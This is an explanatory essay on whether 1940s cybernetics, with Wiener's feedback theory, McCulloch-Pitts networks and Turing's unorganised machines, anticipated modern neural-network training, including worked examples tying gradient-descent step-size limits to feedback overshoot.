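# Cybernetics in the 1940s and its theory of learning machines as a precedent for modern machine learning

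## What cybernetics was and how neural networks are trained today

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), but the work behind the book began around 1940 and involved physiologists, engineers, psychiatrists and logicians. They described machines that correct their own errors, networks of idealised nerve cells, formulas that forecast a signal from its past, and devices that adapt by trial. The field lost ground to artificial intelligence research in the 1960s, but much of this work resembles machine learning, in which a program improves with data instead of following rules a person wrote. Wiener wrote in the preface to the book's second edition (1961) that "the notion of learning machines is as old as cybernetics itself".

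Whether that makes cybernetics a precedent for modern machine learning depends on how today's machines learn. Most of them are neural networks. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, the term "AI" now refers almost entirely to neural networks trained on large data sets, a sharp break with its meaning in earlier decades.

### Training a neural network in 2026

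A neural network is a long arithmetic formula made of many similar parts called units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input (the pixels of a picture, for example), each later layer receives the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. The graph of the fixed function can't be a straight line, because then the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of multiplying and adding.

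Engineers start with random weights, so the model's first outputs are nonsense. They choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. They then reduce it by gradient descent, repeatedly moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a unit has a single input of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and leave out the fixed function. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the right answer is 3, and let the loss be the square of the error, so that the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as the weight changes. Here the slope is twice the error times the input: 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the loss. The update subtracts the slope, scaled down by a small step size, from the old weight. With a step size of 0.05:

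new weight = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The output is now 1.8 and the loss is 1.44, down from 4. A second update moves the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. Further updates bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly right. The step has to be small, though. With a step size of 0.3, the first update would move the weight to 2.9 and raise the loss to 7.84.

Real networks have billions of weights, which changes training in two ways. First, computing the slope over all the data at every step would take far too long, so engineers estimate it from a small random sample of examples each time. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this stochastic gradient method the "optimization workhorse" of modern machine learning. Second, the slope is harder to find for weights in the inner layers. The weight in the example above acts directly on the output,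 but a weight deep inside a network affects the loss only through the units that come after it. Working out which inner parts of a machine caused its success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. Engineers now solve it with backpropagation, which computes in one backward pass how much each weight contributed to the loss.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, go through this procedure several times with different data. In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the aim as maximizing the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss is the negative of this logarithm. It is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of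 0.25, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at certainty. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text itself contains the next token, and this is a large part of why the training data can be so big.

The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France and getting back a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common in text. So engineers next train the model on instructions paired with good responses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that this takes thousands to millions of examples. The loss stays the same, and only the text changes.

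The last stage is training by reward. The model writes an answer and something scores it. The scorer may be a second network trained on human rankings of answers, or an ordinary program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of software passes its tests. The score is a reward signal that indicates success or failure but not which part should change. This stage involves trial and error, but it still uses gradients. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as raising the expected reward by following its gradient. When an answer scores better than usual, an update makes every token choice in it a little more likely, and when it scores worse, a little less likely. The reward takes the place of the right answer, but backpropagation still does the credit assignment inside the network by working out the change for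 each weight.

### Five ingredients

All of this comes down to five things.

1. A network of adjustable units, with weights that something other than the designer's hand can change.
2. A measure of error, such as a loss or a reward.
3. A learning rule, meaning a stated procedure that changes a machine's weights or settings in response to experience. Gradient descent is the usual one now.
4. A way to assign credit to inner units, which today means backpropagation.
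5. Enough data and arithmetic. The usual measure of the arithmetic is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A machine can have some of these without the others. The one-weight example has an error measure and a learning rule but doesn't need credit assignment, since it has no inner units. A network whose designer fixes every weight in advance may compute complex functions and still have no learning rule. The first four are ideas and the fifth is mostly equipment, so the cyberneticians lacked only fast computers if they had all four ideas, and a faster machine would not have supplied a missing one. It is worth checking the work of the 1940s for each of the five separately, because a general resemblance is easy to find.

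### The people and the war

Cybernetics grew out of monthly dinners on scientific method that Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, ran in the 1930s. At each dinner, someone read a paper and the others criticized it sharply. Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became a regular. He and Rosenblueth agreed that the best opportunities in science lay in the neglected areas between established fields, and that a mathematician and a physiologist could work there together only if each understood a fair amount of the other's subject.

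During the Second World War, bombers flew so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow took on a project to predict a plane's course from its past course. Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special equipment to predict curved flight, although the government used the same mathematics for smoothing data.

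The project also led Wiener and Bigelow to think that people steer their movements by what engineers call negative feedback, which corrects a system using the difference between its present state and its goal. Engineers knew that too much feedback makes a machine swing back and forth out of control, so the two asked Rosenblueth whether any patients do the same when they reach for something like a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that some do, and that this condition, called purpose tremor, often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The three published a paper together in 1943.

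Rosenblueth had already presented the ideas in 1942, at a New York meeting sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. Warren McCulloch, of the University of Illinois medical school, attended. He was working on networks of nerve cells with Walter Pitts, a young logician who had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, and their own paper also came out in 1943. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that people often date the field's birth to these two papers. That autumn Pitts moved to MIT to work with Wiener, who showed him some modern vacuum tubes and explained that they were ideal for building his nerve circuits in hardware.

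In the late winter of 1943–44 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann called a meeting at Princeton for engineers, physiologists and mathematicians. The subject had no name yet. In early 1945 von Neumann was in talks with a group that wanted to found a "Teleological Society" (teleology is the study of purposes), but nothing came of it. Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, in the summer of 1947.

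Cybernetics also developed in Britain, where the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published on adaptation in 1940, three years before the two American papers. He worked largely alone. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008), in *The Mechanical Mind in History*, describe Ashby as the most important theorist of cybernetics after Wiener. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, might have rivalled them both, but he died in a traffic accident at 31, on the last day of the war in Europe. The war effort had little use for biology, so the government put most British biologists to work on radar and communications, where they learned electronics and got to know engineers.

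Alan Turing was on the edge of the cybernetics movement. He had defined an abstract computing machine in 1936 and spent the war breaking codes, and he came to thinking machines through logic and computers. But he discussed cybernetics with Wiener when Wiener visited England in 1947, and he later joined the main British cybernetics group.

### The meetings

The Macy Foundation later paid for ten conferences between March 1946 and April 1953. McCulloch chaired them. The core group included Wiener, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, Pitts and von Neumann, along with psychologists, psychiatrists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* gives the title of the first as "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The wording changed several times. In 1949 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, daunted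 by the title's length, proposed using Wiener's word "cybernetics" instead, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears. By 1951 both Wiener and von Neumann had stopped coming. Ashby attended once, in 1952.

*Conjoined Twins* describes the ability of machines to learn from their surroundings as a central topic of the conferences, while the American Society for Cybernetics calls learning in systems a rare subject there. The Society's account seems closer to the record. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the sessions into about 54 units of discussion. The largest group, 17 of them, dealt with the logic machine as a model of brains and computers, and none of his headings is learning. However, the categories are Dupuy's own, and the first five conferences left no published proceedings. Bateson did ask at the first conference whether a computer could learn, or learn to learn.

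The British group was the Ratio Club, a dining club that John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, started in the summer of 1949. It was for people who, in Bates's words, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and it excluded professors so that members could argue freely. Ashby was a member. McCulloch spoke at the first meeting, that September, and the Wellcome Collection's *The Ratio Club* records that Turing joined after that meeting. The club had 21 members in all and met regularly until 1955. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, write that it focused mainly on the brain sciences, whereas the early American group leaned towards mathematics.

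### The main texts

- 1940: Ashby, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium"
- 1943: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology"
- 1943: McCulloch and Pitts, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity"
- 1943: Craik, *The Nature of Explanation*
- 1947: Pitts and McCulloch, "How We Know Universals"
- 1948: Wiener, *Cybernetics*
- 1948: Claude Shannon, "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"
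- 1948: Turing, "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory that stayed unpublished at the time
- 1949: Wiener, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, the public edition of the secret wartime report on prediction
- 1949: Donald Hebb, *The Organization of Behavior*, by a psychologist outside Wiener's circle
- 1961: Wiener, *Cybernetics*, second edition, with new chapters on learning machines and on brain waves

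The last entry needs some care as evidence. By 1961 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images from examples, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that learned to play well enough to beat him. Wiener discusses Samuel's program in the new preface. He already knew of such machines when he wrote the 1961 additions, including the remark that learning machines are as old as cybernetics, so the additions are weak evidence of what anyone had in 1948.

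## Four views of how much the 1940s laid down

Historians, engineers and textbook writers have reached four main conclusions about how much of today's machine learning the cyberneticians already had. Some hold parts of more than one, so a few names appear under several headings.

### The foundations were there and the machines had to catch up

Wiener saw cybernetics as a plan for the future in 1948 and as an existing science by 1961, when he wrote that the automata his first edition "barely forecast" had "come into their own". In his account, the theory came before the equipment.

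Wiener's claim that learning machines are as old as the field rests on the wartime predictor. The predictor's formula for short-term forecasts depends on statistics about how planes have flown over a long period. A mathematician can work out those statistics in advance, but Wiener points out that a computer could gather them from the same flights it is predicting and then set its own formula. The machine's experience would then change its behavior, which is what he means by learning. It would also have a measure of error, since the simplest way to choose the formula is to minimize the average squared error.

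By 1961 Wiener could describe a more general version. An engineer starts with a "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody needs to know, and a set of "white boxes", simple circuits of known structure. The engineer feeds the same random noise into all of them, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages each product over time. Each average gives how strongly that white box should contribute to a copy of the black box. Feedback devices can set these strengths automatically, so the white boxes together become a working copy, though its internal structure may be nothing like the original's. Wiener reports that the method was difficult to build because it depends on multiplying two electrical signals quickly and accurately. The physicist Dennis Gabor's new multiplier worked only up to about 1,000 cycles per second.

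Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, make a similar case for Turing. (Connectionism is the study of intelligence through networks of simple units.) They think he was probably the first person to consider building computing machines out of neuron-like parts connected largely at random and then training them. He called these unorganised machines. He had no general procedure for training them, but he treated finding one as a central problem. To find one, he proposed to program both the network and the "teaching policies" into an electronic computer, let the simulation run for a good while, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. Copeland and Proudfoot regard this as the research plan that connectionists were following nearly fifty years later.

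Turing lacked an adequate computer. When he wrote his report in the summer of 1948, the only electronic stored-program computer was a tiny pilot machine at Manchester, so he worked through his examples on paper. By the time he had a more powerful computer, he had moved on to modeling biological growth. Two MIT researchers, Farley and Clark, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died.

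Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim in their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, which traces machine intelligence back to Wiener's project. They count the model neuron, information theory, control theory, game theory and the modern computer among the products of the 1940s, and write that Wiener's movement influenced nearly everyone responsible for them.

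Their main argument, though, is about goals. The organizers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, who introduced the name "artificial intelligence", wanted machines with abilities that separate humans from animals, such as abstraction, language and logical deduction. The successes of the past decade have come in recognition, prediction and generation, through methods such as compression and learning from reward. Buchanan and colleagues see these as mechanisms that animals share, and therefore as what Wiener was looking for. They suggest calling the present a "Renaissance of Cybernetics" rather than a renaissance of AI.

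They also explain the long delay. Wiener saw that learning machines would have to handle nonlinear relationships, where the output is not proportional to the input, but he had no effective method for them. Even the theory of linear systems was young at the time. In their account, deep networks eventually provided the method by transforming the data a little at each layer until a linear relationship is enough.

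### The decisive idea came later

The university course page *From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation* separates what a network can compute from how it learns. A network of the kind McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 can compute any function of true-or-false inputs, but a person has to design it to do so, and it doesn't change afterwards. Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s had a learning rule that was guaranteed to succeed on any problem the perceptron could represent. That rule worked for a single layer of weights, while backpropagation trains several. Of the five ingredients of modern training, people who hold this view say the 1940s networks had the units but lacked the learning rule and a way to assign credit to inner units.

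According to *Between the Booms*, a history column on AI in *Communications of the ACM*, Rosenblatt's perceptron connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with one layer of weights can recognize only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers between input and output remove this limitation but make training harder, because the procedure has to adjust weights that affect the output by many routes at once.

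Suppose a network has three inner layers of ten units each, and every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. A weight leading into the first inner layer affects a given output along 10 × 10 = 100 separate paths. With ten inner layers, there are a billion paths. Backpropagation avoids following each path separately by reusing its results from one layer to the next.

In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) objects to people who call backpropagation nothing more than the chain rule, the seventeenth-century rule for how a change passes through a series of calculations. His reason is that there are many inefficient ways to apply the chain rule to a big network, and backpropagation is the efficient one. By his account, it was first published in 1970.

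Copeland and Proudfoot, though they admire Turing, add a second missing idea. They argue that the key to training networks was the weight, or an equivalent such as an adjustable threshold. A training procedure can raise or lower a weight slightly, and many such changes bring the network smoothly towards the right answer. Connections in Turing's networks were either on or off, and they call switching one "a savage all-or-nothing shift". The weight in the worked example earlier went from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.14 on its way to 1.5. If it could only have been 0 or 1, the procedure could not have followed a slope in small steps.

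They conclude that Turing seems never to have considered weights, and that his experiments failed as a search for teaching policies. The method he found required a lot of intelligence from the trainer, and Turing himself was disappointed with it. They write that McCulloch and Pitts gave learning only a "perfunctory" discussion.

People who stress the later invention disagree on when it happened. Schmidhuber dates the first deep learning to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, trained networks with many layers by growing them one layer at a time. He credits backpropagation to the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. *Between the Booms* treats a 1986 article in Nature by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams as central. Computing power also matters in this account, but only once there is a method that can use it. Communications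 of the ACM notes that backpropagation needed vast amounts of computing and training data to succeed, and that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

### The working mathematics is statistics

A third group of writers traces most of the calculations used in machine learning to sources outside cybernetics. Some are older than cybernetics, and others developed alongside it in statistics.

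Schmidhuber, a deep-learning researcher who includes his own team's work in his history, dates the first neural network to about 1800. In 1805 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which Carl Friedrich Gauss had apparently worked out about ten years earlier without publishing it. The method takes a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Schmidhuber calls this mathematically identical to a modern neural network without the nonlinear function, with the "same basic algorithm, same error function, same adaptive parameters/weights".

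A small case shows what he means. Suppose there are two examples, an input of 1 with the right answer 2, and an input of 2 with the right answer 3. With a single weight w, the loss is (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)². Least squares gives the best weight directly, as the sum of the inputs times the answers divided by the sum of the squared inputs:

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 8 / 5 = 1.6

Gradient descent on the same loss, with a small enough step size, also ends up at 1.6. It takes many steps, but it still works when the network is too complicated for a direct formula. Gauss used methods of this family in 1801 to find the dwarf planet Ceres after astronomers had lost it. He fitted a predictor to the earlier sightings and worked out where Ceres would appear.

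Schmidhuber also lists the chain rule, which he dates to Leibniz in 1676; gradient descent, which he credits to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847; and its stochastic version, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. So the chain rule, least squares and gradient descent were all at least a century old when Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Schmidhuber concludes that the core of deep learning is "mostly based on simple math of recent centuries". His conclusion concerns where the mathematical tools came from, and he still describes neural networks as closer in concept to cybernetics than to the expert systems and logic programming called AI after 1956.

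The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar history. It traces the core ideas of learning from data back centuries, through Gauss and Ronald Fisher's statistical methods, and includes a 1936 data set that people still sometimes use to demonstrate learning algorithms. Its entry for the 1940s is Hebb's learning rule.

Hardt and Recht begin their history with a table of births and deaths, and don't put least squares at its center. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used parish records from Breslau, a town of about 34,000 people, to estimate how many inhabitants were alive at each age. The English king was then selling life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. He charged fourteen times the annual payment whatever the buyer's age, which undercharged the young and overcharged the old. Halley could use his table to estimate the odds that a person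 of a given age would die within the year, and from those odds a fair price. He needed no theory of why people die. Hardt and Recht conclude that "prediction requires no physics", because unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past observations.

Insurers and later statisticians built on this for two and a half centuries. In 1939 Abraham Wald formalized sorting things into classes as a problem of making the best decision when the probabilities are known. Researchers in the 1960s worked out how to classify from data alone, by fitting a model to labeled examples and testing it on new examples from the same source. Hardt and Recht find today's practice "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s".

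Cybernetics appears in their history only as background. They think the mood that produced it also encouraged people to build artificial neural networks, but they don't present any of this as the source of the method. They also don't claim an unbroken line from the 1960s, because leading AI researchers turned to logic and hand-written rules, and machine learning only began to look like pattern recognition again in the late 1980s.

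The history in *Between the Booms* supports the same view for language. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to write down the rules of English for its speech recognizer and used a statistical model called a hidden Markov model instead. The group's model used the probability of one word following another to guess which word a speaker had said. Training it took a great deal of text, which was scarce before the web. The best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust lawsuits. The linguist Yorick Wilks called the approach "big data, small program". IBM didn't think of the work as AI, and the model used no neural network, but a modern language model also learns in pretraining which words tend to follow which. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has proposed "applied statistics" as a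 better name for AI in general. The column concludes that this name fits most of today's systems but is quite wrong for the AI of the 1960s to the 1980s.

### Cybernetics was a different project

A thermostat turns on the heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmer room changes the thermostat's next reading. Cyberneticians studied loops like this, in which a system's actions change what it responds to next. Some writers think these loops were the core of cybernetics and that machine learning mostly abandoned them.

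Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, describe cybernetics as research on the dynamic principles of stability, adaptability and control in both living things and machines. They write that most learning theory "still takes a mostly static point of view". The theorist assumes a sample of data, picks the model with the smallest average error on it, and asks how well that model will do on new data from the same source. The model does not affect the data. Pretraining a language model fits this description well, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

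Outside the laboratory, predictions often change what happens next. If a navigation service forecasts a clear road, drivers take that road and fill it up. A low credit score can make loans more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Rodemann and Bailie study a related loop inside training itself. In one common method, a model trains on a few labeled examples, guesses labels for a larger unlabeled set, adds its most confident guesses to its training data, and trains again. The data in each round depend on the model from the round before, so they are no longer a random sample, and the usual guarantees about performance on fresh data don't carry over directly. Rodemann and Bailie prove new guarantees that include an extra allowance for how far the procedure has moved the data away from the original sample. They see such work as reviving, almost eight decades later, Wiener's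 ideas about stability, adaptability and control by feedback.

They attribute the long gap partly to funding. They quote Cariani, who wrote in 2010 that cybernetics and AI existed side by side for about a decade, until supporters of symbolic AI got control of national funding in the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". Cariani names self-organizing systems, neural networks and adaptive machines as the areas that suffered. Neural networks eventually returned to the mainstream, but without the emphasis on feedback.

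Rodemann and Bailie find this odd, because the founders of the static theory came out of cybernetics. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis were students of Alexander Lerner, a leading cybernetics researcher. Their best-known paper appeared in 1968 in the control sciences division of the Soviet academy's proceedings, after the statistics division rejected it.

The loop's influence is easier to see in robotics. Shakey, a robot of the 1960s, used its sensor readings to build a model of the room, planned a route inside the model, and then tried to follow it. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, thought this approach was backwards. Insects move fluidly with tiny brains, and Brooks argued that robots should likewise get their intelligence from constant interaction with their surroundings. His company later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Communications of the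 ACM also describes artificial life, a field of the early 1990s in which researchers let self-copying programs mutate and compete inside a computer, as continuing the spirit of cybernetics.

Even Buchanan and colleagues, who would name the present era after cybernetics, think that current systems lack some of the mechanisms for animal-level intelligence that the cyberneticians knew about in the 1940s. They compare a pretrained model to inherited DNA. Evolution builds up knowledge in a species slowly, through random change and selection, but an animal with a nervous system can also keep learning from its own senses. More advanced species depend more on what each animal learns after birth. Buchanan and colleagues think that building a machine that keeps correcting itself through feedback in this way is still an open problem.

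If these writers are right, a reader who searches the 1940s papers for early versions of neural-network training will miss much of what is in them. The cyberneticians were more interested in how a system keeps itself going in surroundings that disturb it than in fitting a model to a data set.

### Where they part

A good deal of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

Wiener moves almost directly from control to learning, because he considers a predictor that adjusts its own formula from experience a learning machine. Someone who dates the decisive idea later can reply that feedback alone isn't training, since most feedback devices correct what they are doing without changing their own settings.

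Whether the machines of the 1940s could learn, including those that existed only on paper, depends partly on whether adjustment by a person counts as learning or only adjustment by a stated procedure does. Copeland and Proudfoot describe Turing's networks as trainable, but an outside trainer had to set the switches, and Turing had no rule for deciding which switches to set.

Later inventors may have had the same ideas independently, so the 1940s work could have come first without influencing them. Buchanan and colleagues believe that Wiener influenced nearly all the pioneers of the period. Copeland and Proudfoot found no sign that Hebb or Rosenblatt had ever heard of Turing's networks, although Rosenblatt did acknowledge a debt to Ashby and Hebb. Much of the mathematics could also have reached modern researchers through statistics rather than cybernetics.

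Computing power was the only obstacle if the other four ingredients of modern training were already in place. In his history, Schmidhuber says he thinks the recent breakthroughs would have been impossible without faster hardware, but he also reports that the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari and a student trained a five-layer network in the late 1960s, when computing cost billions of times what it does now.

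## Is feedback the same thing as training?

Wiener's step from control to learning depends on the meaning of feedback, which he and his colleagues had explained four years before the field had a name. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines terms and classifies examples over seven pages, with no equations or original experiments. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to the wartime predictor project, which he considers a failure. He notes that engineers had long used feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats, and he thinks the founding move of cybernetics was to apply one analysis to machines, animals and deliberate human action.

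The idea that a self-correcting machine might have a purpose was also older than cybernetics. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds it in American psychology and philosophy of the 1910s, partly among people who taught Wiener at Harvard. One of them, Edwin Holt, imagined a swimming creature with a light sensor on each side that drives the fin on the opposite side. With one sensor and one fin the creature can only turn in circles, but with both pairs it swims towards the light. Another, Ralph Barton Perry, was asking by 1917 whether a thermostat's adjustments amount to purpose.

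### How the 1943 paper sorts behavior

Rosenblueth and his co-authors look at an object only from the outside. An output is any change the object makes in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. They leave the object's inner structure to a separate kind of study they call functional. This lets them put a cat and a torpedo in the same class, although their inner structures have almost nothing in common. They then divide behavior into classes and keep subdividing the class that interests them.

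1. Active or passive. In active behavior the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which steers with energy that comes from the air.
2. Purposeful or random. Purposeful behavior heads for a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.
3. With feedback or without. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for its eyes to correct the strike, so no feedback is at work. A machine that keeps steering by the light of its target does use feedback.
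4. Predictive or not. An amoeba follows a moving source to wherever the source is now. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

The second division, between purposeful and purposeless behavior, is the vaguest, as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits. The paper defends it by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the drink, not the sequence of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. The paper also denies that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock moves in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, a roulette wheel is designed to be random, and a person can fire a gun without aiming at anything. By contrast, the paper calls a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

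Engineers use "feedback" in two senses. In the broader sense, some of a machine's output returns as input. In an amplifier, the returned signal has the same sign as the input and adds to it, which is positive feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which the "margin of error" relative to a goal controls behavior. The paper defines teleology as purpose controlled in this way. Philosophers had distrusted the word "teleology" because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. A torpedo's steering doesn't require this, because the distance between its present course and the ship already exists while it is steering.

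"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone too, and shooting with a sling or a bow is higher still. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. The paper argues that a bloodhound doesn't predict, because the strength of a smell indicates only distance. It also suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates people from other mammals. The scale therefore measures how far ahead an animal can predict and leaves out how much it can learn.

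### The loop in numbers

Feedback can also go wrong. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a machine that chases a moving light and badly overshoots when the light turns. The light then pulls it the other way, more strongly than before. If it overshoots again, the swings get wider until the machine misses altogether. The paper compares this to purpose tremor, the cerebellar condition that Rosenblueth had recognized. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Because of this likeness, the paper proposes that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

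One line of arithmetic reproduces both the successful chase and the spilled water. Let x be the machine's position and k the strength of its correction:

new x = x − k × (x − goal)

Subtracting the goal from both sides gives a rule for the error alone:

new error = (1 − k) × error

Everything now depends on k. Starting from an error of 10:

| k | Error at successive steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
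| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | closes in smoothly |
| 1 | 10, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings forever |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | swings wider each time |

The error shrinks only if the multiplier 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2.

Strong correction does harm here because the machine acts on an old reading. With k = 2.5 and an error of 10, it moves 25 units before it measures again, so it overshoots the goal by 15. A machine that could measure and correct continuously, with no delay, would slow down as it approached and never overshoot under this rule, however large k was. Real machines and nerves have delays, and a delayed correction can push in the same direction as the swing. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe this as feedback that turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies.

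### Gradient descent obeys the same equation

Now let x be a weight instead of a position. The simplest loss is quadratic, a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at the best weight:

loss = ½ × c × (weight − best weight)²

The number c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the bowl bends. The slope of this loss is c × (weight − best weight), so one step of gradient descent is:

new weight = weight − step size × c × (weight − best weight)

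This is the feedback equation with the best weight as the goal and k equal to the step size times the curvature. The limit of 2 on k also applies here, so gradient descent on a quadratic loss settles only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the curvature.

The one-weight example from the start of the report follows the same rule. Its loss was (2 × weight − 3)², which has its lowest point at 1.5 and a curvature of 8. The step size of 0.05 makes k = 0.4, so each update removes 40% of the error. The step size of 0.3, which raised the loss, makes k = 2.4, which is over the limit. At the limit, a step size of 0.25, the weight would jump between 0.5 and 2.5 forever. A training run that blows up because its step size is too large fails the way the cerebellar patient does, by overcorrecting.

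The limit is harder to work with in a network with many weights, because the loss usually curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, while the same step size applies to all of them. Suppose the curvature is 8 in one direction and 0.08 in another. A step size of 0.2 is safe, since it gives k = 1.6 in the steep direction, where the error falls to 36% of its starting size in two steps. In the gentle direction k is only 0.016, and halving the error takes about 43 steps. The curvature of a real network's loss also changes as the weights move, so the limit applies only in the neighborhood where a bowl is a fair approximation of the loss.

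Marino (2020), in *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections*, goes further and calls backpropagation itself negative feedback, because it "literally" sends the output errors back through the network. Training as a whole is negative feedback, but the backward pass is only the part of the loop that calculates how the error changes with each weight. The update then changes the weights, and the next examples produce a new error, which completes the loop.

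The backward pass also finds whether raising a weight deep inside a network will raise or lower the output. Nobody knows this in advance, because it depends on the weights that come after it. A torpedo's steering doesn't need this step, since its designer knows that turning the rudder left swings the nose left and can wire the correction accordingly. Understanding a thermostat was therefore enough to arrive at the equation, but not to find the slope for an inner weight.

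### Correcting the action or correcting the machine

The feedback loop and the training loop share an equation but change different things. A torpedo's feedback loop changes its course but not its steering rule, which was set at the factory, so its thousandth run would be no better than its first. Training changes the machine's weights, which are its rule for producing outputs, and the change remains after the error signal has gone.

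Suppose the one-weight machine starts with a weight of 0.5, and the right answer is always 1.5 times the input. For an input of 2, the machine outputs 1 when the answer is 3. A feedback loop that acts on the output with k = 0.5 moves it from 1 to 2, then to 2.5, and on towards 3. But the weight is still 0.5, so if the next input is 10, the machine outputs 5 when the answer is 15, and the loop has to start correcting again. Training instead changes the weight to 1.5, so the machine outputs 15 immediately, without being given the answer.

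Feedback on the action has the advantage that it can adjust to changes after training ends. If the rule changes to twice the input, the trained machine still outputs 15 instead of 20 for an input of 10, because its weight is now fixed. A loop that still receives the error will reach 20. In the same way, a torpedo guided by feedback can correct for a current that pushes it off course, even if its designers never considered that current.

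Rosenblueth and his co-authors acknowledged that they had little to offer on training. They imagined an engineer building a robot that behaves like an animal, using metal parts and many vacuum tubes. The robot could be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". Their scheme has no class for learning. Their method also makes learning hard to see, because an observer who records only inputs and outputs can notice that a machine has begun to respond differently but not what changed inside it.

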